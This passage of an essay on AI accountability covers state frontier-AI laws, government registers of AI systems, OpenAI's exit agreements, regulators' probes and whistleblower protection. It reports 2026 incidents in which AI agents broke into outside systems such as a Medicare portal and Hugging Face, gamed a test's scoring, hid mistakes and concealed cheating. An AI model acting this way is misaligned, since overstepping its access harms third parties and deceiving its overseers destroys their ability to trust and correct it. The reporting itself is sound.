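Companies argue that disclosure could give away trade secrets. The state laws let a developer black out whatever is necessary to protect them, as long as it describes the kind of information removed, gives a reason and keeps the original for five years. The developer decides what is necessary, and nobody in California or New York routinely compares the published version with the original, though the auditor in Illinois can. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a training method or a customer's contract, but a poor reason to withhold who owns a company or who approves access to its models, because a competitor could not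 build anything with those facts.

Security is a stronger reason for withholding some details. A precise account of how a company guards its models would help someone steal them, and a full report of tests on biological weapons might help someone make one. Even a list of employees with access to the best model would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to target. Publishing only the number of these employees and their job titles would avoid most of that danger.

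The cost of compliance is hard to judge because no one has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law. Large developers will also share the cost of administering the New York and Illinois laws. But a company with revenue above $500 million can probably afford both expenses, and California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the Illinois House unanimously. The two companies' support suggests that they expect to be able to afford compliance, although they may also welcome rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet.

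Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call an "emerging patchwork". So far, however, the California, New York and Illinois laws are largely harmonised, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The main differences are the Illinois audit and the deadlines for reporting incidents, and a developer could satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point.

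Anthropic backed SB 53 early but would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom defended state action by pointing to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require equivalent audits and incident reports. Congress could still override all three state laws with a weaker federal law.

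## What government registers of AI systems reveal and omit

Governments have power over AI as lawmakers, buyers and users. A large ministry can keep a small supplier in business with one contract, and a border agency can use software to decide whose luggage to search. Because governments hold most of the information about these uses, a public register of their AI systems relies on departments to report on themselves.

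Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. It covers over 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register leaves out AI in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Two months earlier, Treasury Board official Kara Beckles said there was no "full and complete list" of the AI systems the government used, according to Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects*. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had already compiled a database of hundreds of federal uses from outside government.

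### What the Canadian entries contain

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, studied all 409 entries. They counted the answers in fields with fixed categories, such as a system's status, and coded the written descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms. The framework covers the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgment of the staff who use it. One author coded the descriptions first, and the others discussed and revised the coding. They didn't measure how often separate coders would have agreed, so their counts are more reliable than their interpretations.

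| | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Meant for government employees | 86.3% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Built in-house | 43.3% |
| Built by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Open source | 6.1% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% |

The register is most useful on suppliers. Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems, far more than a typical vendor. BetaKit's *Here are the 400+ ways Canada’s government is currently using AI* gives a figure of 75, but that is the number of times the register mentions the company. Critics of Canada's dependence on American technology could cite either figure. But the register has no field for cost, so readers can't tell a trial subscription from a contract worth millions.

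The entries contain much less about the people who use the systems, and rarely cover how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Some describe a tool as a pilot, which at least warns readers that it may not work. Others describe tools as accurate on tasks where errors are likely. For example, the entry for a tool that checks identity documents states that it works "when certain criteria are met".

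Das and colleagues argue that Canada's AI register presents AI as reliable equipment and hides the decisions AI influences. They don't count the entries with each kind of omission, so it is hard to judge how common each kind is. Many of the omissions also seem to come from the form that departments filled in. The law professor Teresa Scassa lists the form's fields in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, and none of them covers human review, staff training, error rates or appeals. A department that left these out was therefore not necessarily disclosing selectively.

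The large share of systems meant for employees can also give the false impression that few outsiders are affected. One of these systems highlights details for officers deciding whether an employer may hire foreign workers. Another assigns risk scores to packages at the border.

Canada separately requires federal departments to assess the likely impact of automated decision systems on people and publish the results. But Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools that found published assessments for only 4 per cent, though some of the tools may not have needed one. Scassa suggests that each register entry link to any assessment, or at least state whether the department has done one.

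### A traveller looks up Fuzzy Search

The oldest system in the register is Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to find people whose names resemble those in its records. The table shows the main parts of its entry, reconstructed from accounts by Das and colleagues and by BetaKit.

| Field | Information |
|---|---|
| Name | Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 |
| Institution | Canada Border Services Agency |
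| Status | In use since 1994 |
| Purpose | To flag high-risk travellers and goods |
| Capabilities | Searches names across the agency's systems, then scores and ranks the matches |
| Personal information | 28 collections of personal data, the most of any system in the register |
| Developer | An outside vendor developed or maintains it |

Suppose that Samir, an invented Canadian whose name resembles a smuggler's, is searched every time he flies home. The entry tells him that the agency has software that could explain this. It doesn't answer the questions he is likely to ask next:

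- Did Fuzzy Search flag him, or did an officer choose him for another reason?
- How similar must two names be to count as a match, and how often does the agency stop the wrong person?
- Must an officer search everyone the system flags?
- Who checks a match before acting on it, and what training do they have?
- Which record caused the match, and how can he get it corrected?

Das and colleagues consider the system high-risk, but they found almost nothing in the register about how officers review these flags. The list of data collections could still help Samir, because Canada's Privacy Act lets him ask to see what such collections hold about him and request corrections, though the agency can refuse access to protect law enforcement.

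The agency has a good reason to keep some of the answers secret. If it published how similar two names must be to count as a match, smugglers could choose spellings that avoid one. But that reason doesn't apply to the error rate or to whether officers must act on a flag, because publishing those wouldn't help anyone get past the system.

### When suppliers don't tell the government

A department can publish only what it knows, and it often knows little about the products it buys. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much vendors tell their public customers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors 23 open-ended questions in a form called the AI FactSheet. The researchers read 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to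 3 on four topics and settled disagreements through discussion.

Officials could learn most about what a product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark on this topic. They could learn much less about how the vendor had built the product, and 22 forms got the lowest mark for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". The forms were no better on performance. Of the 39, 21 gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city could not compare that product with a rival's, because none of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset.

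The vendors gave two main reasons. Competitors could read what they disclose, because the coalition publishes many of the forms and other documents sent to a government may be released through records requests. Many vendors also build their products on another company's model and don't know what went into it. For example, a vendor that builds a city's chatbot on GPT-4 can't tell the city or its residents what data OpenAI used to train the model.

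Officials did not always ask for more detail. One told the researchers that she cared about how a product solved a problem, not how it worked. Others may lack the expertise to judge a detailed answer. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a confident but false answer could pass.

These vendors chose to take part in a transparency scheme, and others probably disclose less. The study covers American local governments and doesn't show why Canadian entries are incomplete, but some of those entries have similar gaps. For example, Das and colleagues found very little about data sources or users in the entry for Darktrace, a commercial security product at the Canadian Grain Commission.

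Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation, followed by audits and trials. This could work well for the buyer, because a vendor may say things in a meeting that it wouldn't put in a public document, but it helps the public less because they don't hear what the vendor says. As customers, governments could close some of this gap by specifying in the contract which test results the vendor must provide and which of them the government may publish.

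### The American and British schemes

The United States and the United Kingdom have had similar schemes for longer, with different rules on what to include. A December 2020 executive order requires most US federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began in 2021 as a voluntary template, and the government made it mandatory for central departments in early 2024.

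| | Canada | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems that departments are exploring, developing or using | Current and planned uses of AI | Tools that strongly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly |
| Entries | 409 (November 2025) | Over 1,700 (December 2024) | 33 (January 2025) |
| Ordinary office software | Low-risk commercial products left out | Common commercial products left out | Mostly outside the scope |
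| Defence and intelligence | National Defence has entries | Defense Department and intelligence agencies exempt | Departments may withhold details on national security grounds |

The totals can't be used to rank the three governments, because they come from different dates and the British standard is narrower, leaving out most tools that only help staff with their own work. Even allowing for that, the British total was low. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had published a record since the standard became mandatory. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress the following March.

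The US Government Accountability Office, which is independent of the agencies that submit entries, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed AI uses, but 15 of those 20 had given incomplete or inaccurate information. Some had listed uses that turned out not to be AI. In the 2024 US inventory, agencies marked 227 uses as affecting people's rights or safety. The Canadian register doesn't mark such uses, so readers have to identify them from the descriptions.

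Canada's missing entries are harder to count. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register, but some of the others may not use AI. The best-known absence is Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications. Das and colleagues couldn't find it under that name. The immigration department has maintained that Chinook only arranges information in a spreadsheet and contains no AI. If so, leaving it out may be within the rules, but applicants still can't use the register to learn about a tool that affects how officers handle their cases.

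### Policing, defence and intelligence

Secrecy is easiest to defend for systems that protect government networks, because attackers could use a description of the defences. Scassa accepts this argument and thinks some fraud-detection systems may also need to be kept secret. She is less willing to exempt the police. Facial recognition and crime-prediction software affect people who have done nothing wrong, and she thinks the public interest favours disclosure. The Dutch government's register has 13 entries on policing, including examples of both.

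Canada's intelligence agencies have also withheld information from a legislator. The Conservative MP Jagsharan Singh Mahal asked every federal department and agency about its AI contracts, subscriptions and licences. Global News' *Ottawa spent more than $800M on AI contracts over 3 years* reports that the Communications Security Establishment, which handles electronic spying and cyber defence, declined to answer, as did the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The federal police said they had no central database of the information. The answers Mahal received included the sums missing from the register. Two deals accounted for almost three-quarters of the total.

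The agencies are more open about some of their AI uses outside the registers. According to Ground News, CSIS planned to test AI for transcription and translation in early 2026. If CSIS can tell reporters this, it could probably put the same general description in a register.

When AI systems must stay secret, a body with access to classified material can do some of the scrutiny on the public's behalf. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which oversees Canada's security agencies, began reviewing their use of AI in January 2026. It can see documents that no register would contain and can publish its findings with the secrets removed, but its recommendations aren't binding.

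### Has anyone acted on an entry?

On the day the Canadian register came out, BetaKit used one entry to report that the border agency was testing a tool from the Israeli company SeeTrue to detect guns in packages. A later news report on the security agencies cited the register's entry for Document Cracker, which helps diplomats search documents and follow other countries' positions.

Neither report seems to have led to a legal challenge or to a system being withdrawn, and no Canadian entry has clearly done so. The public learned about Chinook through access-to-information requests, according to IMI Daily's *Canada Deploys AI Immigration Screening Framework. Could RCBI Programs Follow?* In 2020, the UK Home Office withdrew an algorithm that sorted visa applications by risk, after two campaign groups took it to court, but the recording standard did not yet exist.

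The register is less than two years old, and a lawsuit can take longer than that to prepare. An entry like the one for Fuzzy Search is also little help in preparing one, because it doesn't show how the system affected a particular person. It may be more useful for deciding what to ask for in a records request.

### Officials' reasons and the next version

According to Global News, Beckles said Canadian officials wanted to list all projects and systems with AI built in, but not each email that an analyst drafts with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Scassa agrees that occasional use needn't be listed, but would include regular use of the same software in official procedures. By that standard, a register could leave out an official who asks a chatbot to summarise one article, but should include a tribunal that has it summarise the evidence in every case.

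The government also presented the register as an early version, compiled from existing records, and asked the public for comments until March 2026. Das and colleagues were therefore judging something close to a draft. Their criticism still matters because the register's fields determine what information departments will collect from now on.

The Government of Canada has promised in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* to add several of the missing facts: how each model was trained, how departments check its quality, how they measure success and what they do about bias. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and in June the government reported that the draft was on schedule. The government will have to get much of this information from vendors for the systems it bought. The plan also mentions accountability measures but doesn't specify whether they include a way for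 someone like Samir to challenge a match.

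## How the public learned of events that AI companies had not disclosed

Outsiders can compare a government's register of AI systems with its contracts and court cases, but an AI company's internal tests leave far less evidence. If a test goes wrong, the company may be the only party that knows. What the public learns then depends largely on whether the company reports the event and whether its staff are free to talk about it.

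### OpenAI's agreements with departing staff

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay.

The terms of the agreement came out partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign it. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had expected to give up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth to stay free to criticise the company. Colleagues who had signed couldn't have said this without breaking the agreement.

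Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to do so and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and carried his signature. He may have signed them without noticing the clause, but outsiders could question his account only because someone had leaked the documents. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

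Publicity changed OpenAI's conduct in this case before any court or regulator had acted. The company competes for a small pool of researchers, and the clause affected the people it needed to hire and keep. They could respond by working elsewhere, much as diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad hygiene grade. People who learn other facts about power over AI usually have less leverage.

### AI agents in other organisations' systems

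An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing the web and running code. In 2026, agents from several companies entered other organisations' systems during training or testing. The table lists some of the main cases, using Australian dates for the Medicare portal.

| Whose agents, and where | Event | Company knew | Company told victim or authority | Public knew | Who brought it out |
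|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: a dormant German wiki | Spring | Before the press report | Not clear | Early September | Reuters |
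| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Not clear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: outside systems | May | Not clear | Not clear | September | A press report, then Google |

The Medicare case has the most complete dates:

Breach to OpenAI's discovery: up to 54 days

Discovery to first notice: at least 29 days

First notice to publication: 14 days

Total: 97 days

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the delay at 84 days, apparently because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days if both dates are given in the same time zone.

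The Hugging Face breach came out much faster because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face published a notice five days after the main attack began, though it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took nine days to discover its role and disclosed it the next day. In the meantime, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that message to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

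The earliest of Anthropic's cases was published between 91 and 120 days after it happened, depending on the date in April. Google's delay was between three and five months.

These delays combine two failures. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI knew anything, which suggests poor monitoring rather than concealment. OpenAI chose to delay for the 29 days after that.

The table can't show which company has the worst record, because a company that searches its old tests thoroughly and publishes what it finds adds more rows than one that never looks. It also omits events that nobody has noticed or reported. Many known events are missing too, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment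 incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late.

### How Australia found out

OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending on skin medicines in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures and got into non-public parts of the portal that publishes Medicare statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that its review found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

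OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past tests after the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they did not discuss the breach, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Nine days later OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency checks that inbox once a day.

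The government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from official emails and text messages. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident's impact "low". The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. By then a ministerial adviser was worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

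The public learned about these messages because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents, and the responsible minister released almost 100 pages on 23 November. Without her request, the public would have known little beyond the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI took too long.

OpenAI's first notice, an email of 10 September, also differed from its later account. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it said the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between. But the minister's briefing of 18 September contained the same assurance as the email, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the breach.

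On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised and agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. One member asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write that email, and Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. His public answer gave reporters a specific, if minor, claim to test, and days later Guardian Australia reported that staff had used AI for parts of the email.

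The hearing met two of Bovens's three conditions for accountability, since OpenAI had to explain itself and members could question the explanation. The third, consequences, could still follow. The government has been examining whether the breach was a crime, and is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome such a law.

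### What victims, investigators and reporters added

A victim can publish without the AI company's permission. In late July, Hugging Face released a detailed technical account of the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with the short update OpenAI had posted. But victims can only describe what they notice, and Services Australia had not noticed anything.

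Outside investigators can correct a company's explanation if it gives them enough access. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a test. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work, including their written reasoning. They concluded that the models could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off those answers as legitimate. This motive is more worrying because it means the models were trying to hide their cheating.

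OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators and giving them this material, but it also set the limits of their investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that they could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although events leading up to the attack began in May. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers a longer period but leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

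NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* says Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki case and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach. NDTV also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others had made them public.

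Reporters changed OpenAI's disclosure policy without any legal power over the company. But they depend on sources, and a company can usually refuse to answer reporters' questions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the Hugging Face attack at a press event two days after the company admitted its role in it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

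The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which can compel answers much as subpoenas do. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

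The investigation concerns unfair and deceptive business practices. Suppose Halden, the invented AI company, advertises that its agents never leave their test environment, but its records describe five escapes. The FTC could demand the records and sue Halden for deceiving customers. If Halden had made no such claim and the escapes had harmed no consumers, the FTC would have a much weaker case, even if the public badly wanted to know about the escapes.

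The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC took early steps in its probe before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so the attack can't have been the original reason for the probe.

The FTC's investigations may produce little public information, because the agency normally keeps them confidential unless it sues or settles. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking about its security practices and use of personal data, and it doesn't appear to have published any findings. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. His membership makes it more important that the agency eventually publish what it learns, though it doesn't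 mean he will go easy on the companies.

### Voluntary reports and the reasons for delay

Some of the most useful disclosures were voluntary. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its past tests and published the three breaches it found. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

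On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The reports described models that hid mistakes from users and one that wrote instructions to conceal cheating. They embarrassed OpenAI, and no law seems to have required the company to publish them.

The same day the company set itself deadlines in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* summarises them:

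| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, which may include notifying third parties | No fixed limit |

The least urgent cases therefore have the firmest deadlines. OpenAI has said the Hugging Face attack would have been in the last group. The six reports didn't include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed the agency about it six days earlier.

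OpenAI explained the Medicare delay by telling the Australian government that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A rushed notice can contain errors, and OpenAI was searching an enormous number of old test runs. The company says it now spends more than $500,000 a day on such reviews.

Hugging Face faced the same uncertainty and published anyway. In its notice of 16 July, the company said what it didn't yet know, and it later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted, what data was affected and what role other parties played, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Under European data protection law, companies must similarly notify a regulator of most personal data breaches within 72 hours of learning about them, but can supply the details later.

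Kwon accepted this criticism in Sydney, saying it was "better to inform even with partial information". By then OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That case was easier because the company now monitors its tests in real time, but it suggests a month's silence wasn't necessary.

Security is a good reason to keep a weakness from the public until its owner has fixed it, since other attackers could exploit it, but it is also a reason to tell the owner sooner. A delay in publication can also be justified when a breached company wants to warn its customers first. A government agency, however, may want a delay only to avoid embarrassment. To protect victims, a developer could publish the number of organisations its agents had affected each month, and their sectors, without naming them.

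### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Legal protection could let employees report some of these events sooner. California's SB 53 and the European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, offer some protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

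| | California SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Breaches of federal law involving AI; security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology; failures to respond to serious public dangers |
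| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress and certain colleagues |

In a hypothetical case, Priya, an engineer at Halden in San Francisco, discovers that the company's AI agents entered a hospital's booking system during a test. Her manager decides not to tell the hospital.

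SB 53 protects her only if her job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a danger or that Halden has broken SB 53. A breach of a booking system probably doesn't qualify by itself, because the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. An older California law might help her more, because it protects employees who report suspected violations of any law to the authorities. The proposed federal Act would help if the breach violated federal law.

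None of these American measures clearly protects her if she goes to a newspaper. The EU directive sometimes would, for example if she had reported the breach to an authority and it failed to act in time, or if the public faced imminent danger. But it may not cover someone who works for an American company in California.

There is a reasonable case for favouring authorities over newspapers, because Priya might misunderstand the test or reveal a weakness that the hospital hasn't fixed. But an authority may keep the matter to itself, and the exit agreements became public only because people spoke to a reporter. A rule like the European one, which allows publication when official channels fail, seems a better compromise.

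SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. This helps managers who want to know about problems, but Priya's manager already knows. The federal bill would also go further by preventing companies from using employment agreements to make staff give up their rights under it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

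Campaign groups also collect information about AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. It did so as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its move away from non-profit control.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home during dinner. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about the bill. Calvin said Musk didn't fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics while legislators were considering the bill. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group for its communications with journalists and congressional offices about the company's restructuring.

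Kwon defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly disagreed with the company's approach.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking who funded the groups and whether they had worked with Musk. It does much less to justify asking about a state safety bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a non-profit. A request for messages with journalists and former employees can also discourage future sources, even if the group refuses it. Answering such a request takes a far larger share of the budgets of OpenAI's critics than sending it takes of OpenAI's.

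The Midas Project kept speaking out after the subpoenas, and a few months later it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The subpoenas' effect on people who were still deciding whether to speak to such a group is much harder to measure.
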